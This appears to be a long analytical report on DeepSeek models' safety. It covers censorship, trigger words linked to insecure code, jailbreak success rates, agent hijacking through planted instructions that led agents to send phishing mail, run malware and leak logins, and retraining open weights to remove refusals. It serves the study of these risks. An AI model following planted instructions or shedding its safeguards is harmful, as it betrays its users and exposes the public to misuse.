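Studies disagree about whether DeepSeek's censorship varies by language. CAISI found V3.1 much more aligned with the Party in Chinese than in English. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which compared three Chinese chatbots using more than 100 prompts, found almost identical censorship in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese, with DeepSeek refusing more often than the other two. A likely reason for the disagreement is that CAISI ran the weights by themselves, while a finished chatbot also has any filters its operator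 has added. Lim and Röttger (2026) note in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* that there is little evidence on differences between languages in general.

### Training the censorship out

Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, other companies can try to undo the political training. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did so in February 2025, within a month of R1's release, and called its version R1 1776, after the year of American independence. According to *R1 1776*, an entry in the software directory There's AI For That, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, gathered some 40,000 user prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 further on proper answers. The training examples included written reasoning, which R1 tended to skip on these subjects.

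Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples, using human reviewers and other language models to judge whether it evaded questions or gave sanitised answers. Perplexity says in *R1 1776*, its description of the model, that the censorship is gone and the model has kept its ability in mathematics and reasoning. These are the company's claims about its own product, and a test built around the same list of topics as the training would provide little evidence about how the model handles other topics.

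In its tests, however, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency "consistently found" that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the embedded guidance. This finding and Perplexity's can both be true. A refusal is easy to spot and replace with an answer, but it is harder to find every answer that leaves out an inconvenient fact, especially for a developer who doesn't know the fact. Perplexity also had the money and staff to retrain a very large model, which most companies building on DeepSeek lack.

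### Do political words make DeepSeek's code worse?

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike claimed that censorship makes R1's code less secure. According to its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned something the Party considers sensitive. If the claim is right, censorship can harm people who use R1 for code and never ask it a political question.

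CrowdStrike gave R1 and several other models plain programming tasks, then repeated the tasks with extra context, such as a description of the customer, a politically sensitive term or both (Uren, 2025, *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*). It ran each combination of 50 tasks and 121 variations of the added wording five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and scored the code from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable), according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. The flaws included passwords written directly into the code and careless handling of user input.

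Without trigger words, R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time, according to HEAL Security. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that the rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or about 43%. CrowdStrike cautions, in a statement carried by SecurityBrief UK, that the trigger words make code less secure on average, not every time.

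The worst single result, 27.2%, is weak evidence. Each variation was tested on 50 tasks run five times each, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers out of 250, where the ordinary rate would give about 48. Among 121 variations, a few will do badly by chance, and repeated runs of the same task are less informative than new tasks. A consistent rise across many unrelated political terms would be much harder to attribute to chance, and CrowdStrike does report the effect for Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet.

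Some of the difference could also come from the type of software requested. An industrial control system needs different code from a web page, and a model may be worse at writing it. Comparing the code a model writes for the same system in Tibet and in an uncontroversial place would settle this for any one example.

CrowdStrike's explanation is that DeepSeek, in training R1 to follow Party values, unintentionally taught it to associate certain words with something bad, which then affected the code it wrote. AI researchers call this "emergent misalignment". In a passage quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, CrowdStrike says it is unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models to write insecure code on purpose. That seems right, because a saboteur would want a particular flaw he knew how to exploit, and a somewhat higher rate of assorted mistakes would be of little use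 to him. VentureBeat's headline that DeepSeek "injects" bugs suggests an intention that CrowdStrike did not find.

CrowdStrike's refusal figures make the link to censorship more convincing. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, 45% of the time, even though it had planned a valid answer in its reasoning. R1's political training clearly affects programming tasks. It may plausibly also degrade the code that R1 agrees to write, but that is less certain, and the results are for R1, not V4 or V4.1-Flash. The organisations at risk would be those that serve Tibetans, Uyghurs or Falun Gong members and use the model to build their software.

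### Who is harmed?

Critics say the main harm is to people who mistake a slanted answer for a neutral one. A civil servant who asks DeepSeek for a briefing on Taiwan may suspect bias, but someone using another company's product may not know that a DeepSeek model wrote the answer. The Swedish agency warns that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives this way under the EU AI Act's current rules.

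Intelligence agencies see DeepSeek as a tool of foreign influence. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) found that DeepSeek described Estonia's restored independence in 1991 in fairly neutral terms but became more evasive and ideological on recent events. DeepSeek often said it could not answer when asked in Chinese or English about a 2023 statement by China's ambassador to France that former Soviet republics have no effective status in international law. When the Estonian service asked about the killings of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, DeepSeek added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue", according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington.

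CEPA also describes an audit in which the group Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's replies in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points. Seven questions are too few to show how often this happens, but the results suggest that an official who checks a model only in English could miss problems in the answers it gives Russian-speaking citizens.

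These studies all examine what the model writes, not whether readers believe it, so its alleged influence on public opinion is a reasonable fear but still unmeasured.

### Does censorship make other dangers more likely?

Political censorship has almost nothing to do with the uplift complaint, which is about technical help with causing mass harm. Censorship withholds or distorts facts about China, and a model that won't discuss Tiananmen Square may or may not be able to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Neither CAISI's 190 questions on Chinese history and politics nor any count of political refusals measures a model's ability to help cause mass harm.

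Censorship can make a model look safer than it is. *InfoOps Bench* found that DeepSeek's low compliance with some requests for propaganda came partly from refusing to discuss China, not from detecting harm. A tester who saw only the overall score would credit DeepSeek with caution, even though the same model might help with a false claim about an election in Brazil.

A better argument for connecting the two subjects is that censorship shows a developer can shape a model to suit a state, and DeepSeek has done this in weights that people all over the world now run. If the Chinese government can require censorship, it might also require other behaviour, such as flawed code for chosen targets or the hidden trigger of a "sleeper agent". This argument deserves to be taken seriously because the means exist and the company is subject to Chinese law.

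DeepSeek's political censorship is weak evidence that the model has been secretly sabotaged. The political training follows from a published rule, and anyone can detect it by asking about Taiwan. Sabotage would need a secret order and would have to go undetected by every security researcher who downloads and inspects the model's files. It would also harm the model's users, so it would belong with the complaint about data security. It would not show whether the model helps someone build a weapon.

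DeepSeek's political refusals are also fragile. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that jailbreaks eventually got past 87.5% of DeepSeek's initial refusals in English, 57.6% in Chinese and 26.6% in French. This counts against a related argument, that DeepSeek can evidently train a model to refuse when Beijing wants it to, so any weakness in its other safeguards must be a choice. DeepSeek does seem to have put more effort into political refusals than a company outside China would, but it has not found a way to make them reliable.

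## How often do DeepSeek models comply with harmful requests?

DeepSeek models comply with nearly all harmful requests when a tester uses a jailbreak. In published tests, the attack success rate was 94 to 100% for R1, R1-0528 and V4 Pro. Some American models did almost as badly in early 2025, but newer American models do far better. DeepSeek models are also unusually easy to hijack when they work as agents, which puts their own users at risk.

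### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate depends on what the tester counts as an answer. In its 2026 tests, CAISI had other models judge whether each reply was "fully compliant". When Cisco, the American network-equipment company, tested R1 in early 2025, it used software to detect refusals and had people check the results.

The rate also depends on how hard the tester tries. Cisco's software looked for a working jailbreak for each request, and Cisco counted the request as a success if the software found one. A rate of 100% on that test means that a determined attacker got the model to comply with every request, not that the model answers every harmful question it receives.

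An attack success rate doesn't measure whether the answers were correct, useful or available elsewhere. A model that drafts a scam email has complied with a harmful request, but any competent fraudster could have written one without help. Tests that mix such requests with more dangerous ones give both the same weight.

A jailbreak could raise a model's attack success rate while making its answers less useful. CAISI measured the relevant detail in replies by looking for keywords that a full answer would include. Jailbreaks often reduced this detail in replies from GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that was the main subject of those tests.

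The measure can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that refuses openly malicious requests may still help someone who hides their motives. CAISI gave each of its 30 hacking requests a clearly malicious purpose, because security researchers do much of the same work legitimately. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws, without the openly malicious wording.

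### Cisco's test of R1

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania picked 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. They jailbroke R1 on all 50, and the assessment cost less than $50.

Cisco's announcement contrasted R1 "starkly" with other leading models, but the only rival whose results it described in the text was OpenAI's o1. It left the rest to a chart. ITPro reported the other figures, which make the contrast much less stark:

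| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Requests answered, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 26% or 36% | 13 or 18 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% | 13 |

ITPro reports a figure of 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Capacity, a telecoms trade publication, reports 36%. Both percentages correspond to a whole number of requests, so arithmetic doesn't rule out either one, but Claude did far better than R1 in either case.

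The table contradicts the claim that DeepSeek is uniquely unsafe. R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, differ by two requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o, which OpenAI ran on its own servers and could have added filters to, answered 43 of the 50. A commenter on Cisco's post pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better".

OpenAI's o1-preview, however, resisted about three-quarters of the attacks. It is the closest match for R1 because both models reason before they answer. OpenAI released it before R1 came out, so safeguards much stronger than R1's were possible at the time.

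Cisco set the models' "temperature" to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word each time and so makes the results easier to repeat. This does not strengthen the safeguards, so ITPro was also wrong to write that the testers had configured each model to follow its guardrails as strictly as possible.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised" R1's safety. The test can't show this, since Meta is one of the richest companies in the world and its model complied with 96% of the harmful prompts. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of how R1 reasons, more directly compares R1 with V3, the model DeepSeek built it on. It found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe, which would suggest that the reasoning training weakened the safeguards. If so, o1-preview, which is also a reasoning model, shows that a developer can avoid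 or repair the damage.

The same study found that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on R1 itself and on small models from Google and Meta. Another early assessment, *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), found R1 less safe than OpenAI's o3-mini. It noted that OpenAI does not disclose all of o3-mini's safety mechanisms, so it is hard to say why o3-mini did better.

### Why CAISI found a much wider gap

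In a 2025 evaluation by NIST's CAISI, R1-0528 answered 94% of "overtly malicious" requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested.

Ticong gives different figures, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. The first range excludes NIST's 94%, so it may describe the other DeepSeek models or particular kinds of request, and it is better to quote NIST's own figures.

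The gap between R1 and GPT-4o was 14 percentage points in Cisco's test, while the gap between DeepSeek and American models was 86 points in CAISI's, mainly because the American results differ so much between the two tests. DeepSeek's results hardly differ. If R1's true rate in Cisco's test had been 94%, as in CAISI's, it would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of answering all 50 requests.

Much of that difference probably comes from the choice of models. Cisco's comparison used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, whereas the American models CAISI tested all came from 2025, after American developers had another year to improve their safeguards. R1-0528 was also newer than R1, but its safeguards were not much stronger.

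The attacks also differed. Developers can train a model to resist a common jailbreak, or write a filter that recognises it, so companies that keep up with common jailbreaks will do well on CAISI's test. It is harder to defend against software that keeps trying new attacks, as Cisco's did. CAISI's requests were also openly malicious, which makes them easier to recognise than some of HarmBench's. And if CAISI left the American companies' filters switched on, as it did in 2026, the filters partly explain the 8% figure.

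Results can depend heavily on how a test is designed. In a later study of 15 models, Cisco compared attacks made in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. The success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, and some models were more vulnerable to the single message. CAISI's 8% and Cisco's 86% come from different tests, so the difference between them does not measure the progress of American models.

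Within CAISI's own test, however, the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss. The filters may explain part of it for GPT-5 and Opus 4, but gpt-oss is an open-weight model that people can run without OpenAI's filters. If NIST's 8% is a plain average of all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three answered none. That would still be far below R1-0528's 94%.

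### The newest results

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that V4 Pro refused every harmful request they made directly. When they used jailbreaks to get round its safeguards, it answered 98 to 100% of requests in every field they tested, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The three work at FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems for such weaknesses. They used DeepSeek's own API, so any filters DeepSeek ran there did not stop the jailbreaks.

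They also report that V4 Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. By contrast, jailbreaks seemed to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. But V4 Pro's good performance on ordinary chemistry questions does not prove that its answers to dangerous ones were correct.

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with other Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's V4. It judged GLM-5.2 "potentially more robust" than those models against both jailbreaks and hijacking. GLM-5.2 also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than they did, though still many more than the American models.

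FAR.AI found that V4 Pro refused every direct request. The two results probably differ because the tests asked different kinds of questions. CAISI calls its biology questions "sensitive", and a student might ask a sensitive question as well as a poisoner. A model that refuses every openly harmful request may still answer many sensitive ones.

Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company, tested V4 alongside Anthropic's Claude and two other open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Nemotron 3 Ultra from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Those three refused 96 to 99% of HarmBench requests, and a public collection of known jailbreaks failed against all of them. DeepSeek was the "one outlier". The results are consistent with CAISI's, but they deserve less weight because this is a vendor's own test and, as Ubicloud notes, developers optimise heavily for such public benchmarks.

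If these results are right, DeepSeek's poor scores can't be explained by its being Chinese or publishing open weights, because other Chinese developers and other publishers of open weights have done better. The more likely cause is how much effort DeepSeek puts into its safeguards. All of this evidence is about V4, so V4.1-Flash needs its own tests to show whether its safeguards are better.

### What DeepSeek has published about safety

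DeepSeek reported its own safety tests of R1 in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model, in the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It rated the safety of the model itself as "moderate", about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as "superior" with DeepSeek's "risk control system" added. DeepSeek acknowledged that jailbreaks can make R1 produce plans for making explosives, and that R1's reasoning can make such plans more workable. It also warned that further training can undo the safeguards of any public model.

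DeepSeek's "moderate" rating is fairly consistent with Cisco's findings. Cisco had jailbroken GPT-4o on 43 of 50 requests, so a model about as safe as GPT-4o was not very safe against a determined attacker.

According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), R1 and V3 did slightly better than o1 and GPT-4o on standard safety tests but were vulnerable to jailbreaks. Security Boulevard describes DeepSeek's publication of these results as a step towards openness, because Chinese companies had disclosed less about safety than American ones. That is fair, though people had already been downloading R1 for months when the results were published.

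The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains how DeepSeek trained R1 to be safe. The company gathered 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used them to train a separate model that scores answers for safety. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used these scores to train R1 to give safer answers. The scoring covered R1's written reasoning as well as its final answer. This was sensible, because *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* found that the reasoning often contained unsafe material that the final answer left out.

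This last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used ordinary, non-technical requests and these scores only in the final 400. DeepSeek says that more such steps may teach a model to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of giving better answers. So R1 did have safety training, contrary to what some critics assume, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* seems right that it was not extensive.

The paper's detailed safety results are in a supplement. An online summary of the supplement, *Chapter 11 of DeepSeek-R1*, appears to be machine-written, so its figures need checking against the original. According to this summary, more than 20% of R1's answers to the test questions were unsafe without the risk control system and about 8.5% with it. Every model in the comparison, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave more unsafe answers when DeepSeek tried 2,232 jailbreaks. With the risk control system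 on, R1 rejected 87.3% of the jailbroken requests.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's success rate of 98 to 100% against V4 Pro on DeepSeek's own API. The differences in models and attacks may fully explain the gap, but DeepSeek may also apply its filters less strictly to API customers than it did in its own tests. Either way, FAR.AI's result is a reason not to assume that DeepSeek's hosted service is as safe as the company claimed in 2025.

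The "superior" rating also depends on a system that does not come with the weights, so a hospital that downloads the model gets the version rated "moderate".

### Agent hijacking

CAISI's finding on agent hijacking often appears beside the jailbreak figures, but it concerns a different danger. A person who jailbreaks a model is trying to misuse it, whereas the user of a hijacked agent is the victim.

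Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions than agents built on leading American models, according to NIST. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on the user's login details. CAISI has since repeated that DeepSeek's models are more vulnerable than leading American ones.

A hospital cannot work out how often its own agent would fail from "twelve times", because that ratio fits rates of 1% and 12% as well as rates of 8% and 96%. NIST also does not say whether the "frontier" American models in the comparison include gpt-oss. The finding is a good reason to choose a different model for an agent that reads outside mail, but it is not a basis for estimating how many records the hospital would lose.

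In 2026 CAISI hid hijacking attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones. An open-weight model can therefore resist known hijacking attacks, which makes DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 harder to excuse.

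Training a model to refuse harmful requests will not necessarily prevent hijacking, because a planted instruction may look harmless. An instruction to forward a file, for example, resembles an assistant's normal work. Whoever sets up the agent can limit the damage by restricting which files it can open and where it can send them, and by requiring a person to approve anything sensitive. These precautions also make sense for American models, which have a lower but nonzero failure rate.

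### Removing safeguards from open weights

A model's trained safeguards are stored in its weights, the same billions of numbers that hold its knowledge of chemistry or French, and no separate mechanism enforces them. Anyone who has the weights can continue training the model on different examples until it stops refusing. Perplexity did this openly when it retrained R1 to answer questions about Chinese politics, and the same general approach works on refusals that protect people from harm.

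*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) calls R1's guardrails "illusory and easily removed" and says the same of other open-weight models. This weakness also applies to American open-weight models, including Llama, gpt-oss and Nemotron.

Murphy and colleagues extend the criticism to some closed models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, because the developers of these models let customers train customised versions. A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least inspect customers' training data, close accounts or withdraw the feature. DeepSeek and Meta have no such control over downloaded copies of their models.

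Retraining a model as large as V4 Pro takes skill and expensive hardware that most people lack. But once one person has done it, they can upload the altered model, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run it.

The difference between 94% and 8% therefore matters for a public chatbot, or for a casual fraudster who will give up after a few refusals. It hardly matters for a capable attacker who downloads the weights, because he can remove the safeguards from gpt-oss as well as from a DeepSeek model, and will choose between them based on what each can do without safeguards.

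## Could DeepSeek models help cause a catastrophe?

There is no good public evidence that a DeepSeek model has given anyone an ability to cause mass harm that they lacked before. Even Anthropic, one of R1's harshest critics, concluded that R1 was not capable enough to do this. V4 Pro is harder to judge. CAISI found it about as capable overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as a possible biological risk, but CAISI's published evaluation does not cover help with weapons.

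### Three conditions

A DeepSeek model could help someone cause a catastrophe only if three conditions are met. The model must be capable enough to help a person overcome an obstacle that they couldn't overcome with a textbook or search engine. It must lack safeguards, or the person must be able to remove them. The person must also want to cause mass harm and have everything else needed to do it, such as money, materials and practical skill.

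Because all three must hold, the risk is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(capable) × P(safeguards fail, if capable) × P(someone willing and able uses it, if both hold)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 5% chance of being capable enough and an attacker has a 90% chance of getting past its safeguards. A new jailbreak that raises the 90% to 100% increases the overall risk by a ninth, while a new version of the model that raises the 5% to 50% increases it tenfold.

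A jailbreak score measures only how well a model's safeguards hold up. For an open-weight model, the result was largely predictable without a test, because a skilled attacker can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The score doesn't measure whether the model's answers are useful or whether anyone could act on them.

### Anthropic's tests of R1

Much of the case against R1 on biological weapons comes from Anthropic. The company tested whether models would produce information about biological weapons that is not on Google and not easy to find in textbooks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, in February 2025 that DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever".

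In the same answer he added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," but he thought they might become so later that year or the next.

Amodei used "worst" to mean that the model did not refuse. He gave no scores and did not say how accurate or useful its answers were. Earlier in the interview, he had said that a model's power matters most, and that a weak model is no concern whether or not its developer releases the weights. By his account, then, R1 had no working safeguards but was not yet capable enough for that to matter much.

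Seven months later, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave figures in *Questions for the Record* (2025), his written answers to members of the House Select Committee on the CCP. Anthropic had given R1-0528 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, all of which specialists had rated "concerning". R1-0528 refused four (16.7%), while two Claude 4 models refused 13 (54.2%) and 12 (50%).

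Twenty-four questions is a small sample. If they were a random selection from all such questions, R1-0528's true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 36%. The difference from Claude is still probably real. If the models refused equally often, a gap as wide as 4 refusals against 12 would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

In the question Clark was answering, Representative Haley Stevens said that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests", but on Anthropic's 24 questions, the Claude models failed to refuse 11 and 12 times. Both statements can be true, because Stevens was describing prompts with clearly malicious intent and the 24 questions may have been less blunt. Still, Clark gave the numbers without correcting the impression that Claude generally refuses such questions.

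Claude's refusal rate depends heavily on the questions. In *FUSE* (2026), a set of tests that press a model for dangerous information over several rounds of conversation, Claude Opus 4 scored 97.0 for its defences in biology. A model of the same generation can score almost perfectly on one set of questions and no higher than about 50% on another.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Clark used the same answers to ask Congress for tighter controls on chip exports to China. That is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's less specific claims, such as Clark's remark that R1-0528 was "freely responding" to harmful questions about biological weapons.

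It also lends credibility to Clark's statement that DeepSeek's R1 models "did not possess capabilities that would create materially new national security risks", since a rival that wanted to make DeepSeek look dangerous had good reason to leave this out. Clark added that R1-0528 did about as well as the original R1 on Anthropic's biodefence tests and trailed the best American models by about six months in most areas.

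Clark also wrote that "uninhibited" models like R1-0528 could help people who mean harm with work that a properly safeguarded model would refuse. This is consistent with his other statement only if the help is small or if these people could already get similar help elsewhere.

### Grades for danger that mostly measure refusals

Some newer scores sound as if they measure the risk of catastrophe, but they mostly record how a model responds to bad requests.

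*FUSE* gives V4 Pro a defence score of 73.3 for chemistry and biology together, up from 60.2 for V3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 both score in the mid-90s. DeepSeek's models lost marks mostly for how much dangerous content they produced, and less for failing to detect where the conversation was heading. This breakdown can help developers fix the safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the content was correct or hard to find elsewhere.

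*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades developers on the kinds of risk listed in the EU's code of practice for powerful models. Its overall grades run as follows:

| Developer | Country | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 73.5 | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 67.5 | B |
| xAI | US | 59.6 | C+ |
| Z.ai | China | 59.3 | C+ |
| Google | US | 50.9 | C |
| Alibaba | China | 48.3 | C |
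| Meta | US | 33.9 | D+ |
| DeepSeek | China | 31.6 | D |
| Mistral | France | 17.9 | F+ |

The evidence behind the "systemic risk" grades includes direct requests for chemical or biological harm, requests for hacking code, and multiple-choice questions about whether the model wants power. None of these tests compares people who have the model with people who don't, so a D is less alarming than it may sound. The table also shows that a company's nationality is a poor guide to its score. DeepSeek is within three points of Meta and well above Mistral, and Z.ai is level with xAI.

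### A "DeepSeek for bioweapons"

Steven Adler, who used to lead the testing of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, made the best argument for worrying about DeepSeek in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (May 2025). His argument concerns a later model, not R1.

He began with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released the week before. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would "significantly help" people with a basic scientific background to make and use biological weapons. No earlier model had reached that level.

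Adler then argued that other companies would soon match it. The methods for building such models are mostly known, he wrote, and DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within four months of its preview. Anthropic responded to its own warning by adding security for the weights and strengthening its defences against jailbreaks. No law required it to, so another developer might do neither. If that developer published the weights, nobody could later impose safeguards on them.

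Adler acknowledged that R1 was not yet very capable in biology. He used DeepSeek as his example because it publishes its weights and is outside American jurisdiction, but he said other groups might build such a model first.

He also set out the main objections, which were that Anthropic might be wrong about Opus 4, that few people want to attack others with a disease, and that getting laboratory materials might be harder than getting advice. He replied to the last that Anthropic had tested whether the model could help people acquire materials. On the other two, he thought it rash to assume that Anthropic was mistaken.

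Adler's reply shifts the burden of proof, which is fair when a mistake could kill a great many people. But "cannot rule out" reflects the limits of the test as much as the abilities of the model. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai AI Lab similarly could not rule out that most models it tested were in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, the middle of three levels. It said that any stronger claim would need a more detailed assessment. Such a finding is a good reason to run a better test before releasing the weights.

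### How far behind is V4 Pro?

Adler's prediction depends on how quickly open models catch up. In 2026, CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

CAISI calculates the lag by treating models like students sitting an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task depends on the difference between them:

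p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. So on any given task, Opus 4.6 has about three times V4 Pro's odds of success, and GPT-5.5 has about twelve times V4 Pro's odds.

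DeepSeek's own estimate of V4 is less flattering than the model's benchmark scores. The company wrote that V4 trails the best models by about three to six months, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*. McGuire, in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, notes that DeepSeek's paper rates V4's reasoning as equal to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were then about half a year old. DeepSeek's estimate differs from the US government's by only a few months.

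The eight months is an average, and it hides a large difference between fields:

| Field | Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |

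In the natural sciences, V4 Pro matched an American model only two months older. The eight-month gap may therefore overstate how far DeepSeek lags in the field that matters most for biological weapons. But the two science tests don't separate models very well. GPT-5.4 mini is far weaker than Opus 4.6 overall (749 points against 999), yet it scored 74% on FrontierScience, which mixes physics, chemistry and biology, against 72% for Opus 4.6. Neither test measures whether a model can help with practical laboratory problems, such as cell cultures that keep dying.

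Adler was roughly right about the timing. DeepSeek released V4 Pro eleven months after Opus 4 came out, and by CAISI's measure it matches GPT-5, which came out three months after Opus 4. Open models seem to catch up with the general ability of a worrying closed model in about a year. CAISI's evaluation doesn't show whether V4 Pro also matches Opus 4's knowledge of biological weapons.

### What OpenAI's caution about GPT-5 implies

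OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5 offers an indirect clue to the risk. OpenAI classed the reasoning version as "High" for biological and chemical risk in the system card it published with the model in August 2025. Under the company's rules, a model at that level could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this and was applying the level as a precaution.

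Even if V4 Pro is about as capable as GPT-5, it may not be "High" as well. OpenAI based its decision about GPT-5 on biology tests, whereas CAISI compared general ability, and two models with the same average can differ a good deal in one subject. OpenAI's decision was also a precaution, so applying it to V4 Pro wouldn't establish that V4 Pro is "High".

A developer with OpenAI's rules and a model as capable as GPT-5 would have had good reason to test the model for biological risk before releasing it. DeepSeek needed the test results sooner than OpenAI did, because it cannot add filters to weights that people have already downloaded.

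The right test would start with a version of V4 Pro retrained to stop refusing, because a serious attacker would use that version. Testers would then have specialists check its answers, and see whether people with the model get further than people with only the internet.

### Do models help beginners in a laboratory?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a large randomised trial that made that last comparison, though with other models. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. Some could use language models, and others could use only the internet.

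The language models made no clear difference. The main sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the people who had them and 6.6% of those who had only the internet, or four or five people in each group. People with a language model did better on four of the five separate tasks, most noticeably growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. A trial this size can rule out an enormous benefit for beginners, but not a moderate one.

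The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, roughly the generation that V4 Pro has caught up with, so the results are moderately reassuring about beginners using V4 Pro. They are much less informative about a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step, and they don't establish what a later model might do.

The trial also shows why a written test is a poor measure of uplift. A model can score 90% on hard science questions while most people using one still fail in the lab. The third condition includes practical skill, equipment and materials, and a better chatbot supplies only part of these.

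If the lag stays at eight months, open models will reach GPT-5.5's general level by about the start of 2027. A trial with the best closed models of 2026 would therefore give some advance notice of what people will be able to download.

### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack requires no laboratory, so a capable model alone could take an attacker further. V4 Pro is weakest in this area. CAISI's hacking benchmark consists of 285 difficult challenges from a training platform built by Arizona State University. V4 Pro scored an estimated 32%, the same as GPT-5.4 mini and less than half of GPT-5.5's score.

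Someone who wants to attack a power company therefore has to choose between V4 Pro, which will do what he asks once he has jailbroken it, and GPT-5.5, which is far more capable but which OpenAI can monitor for misuse and stop him from using. Defenders can use the strongest model openly to find faults and repair them before attackers find them. Their advantage lasts as long as open models lag behind, and it depends on defenders making the repairs.

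Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* (December 2025) mentions reports of cyberattacks involving DeepSeek models but finds few concrete cases of serious harm. It says V3.2, the company's newest model at the time, was probably not capable enough to be dangerous.

### DeepSeek's tests for dangerous capabilities

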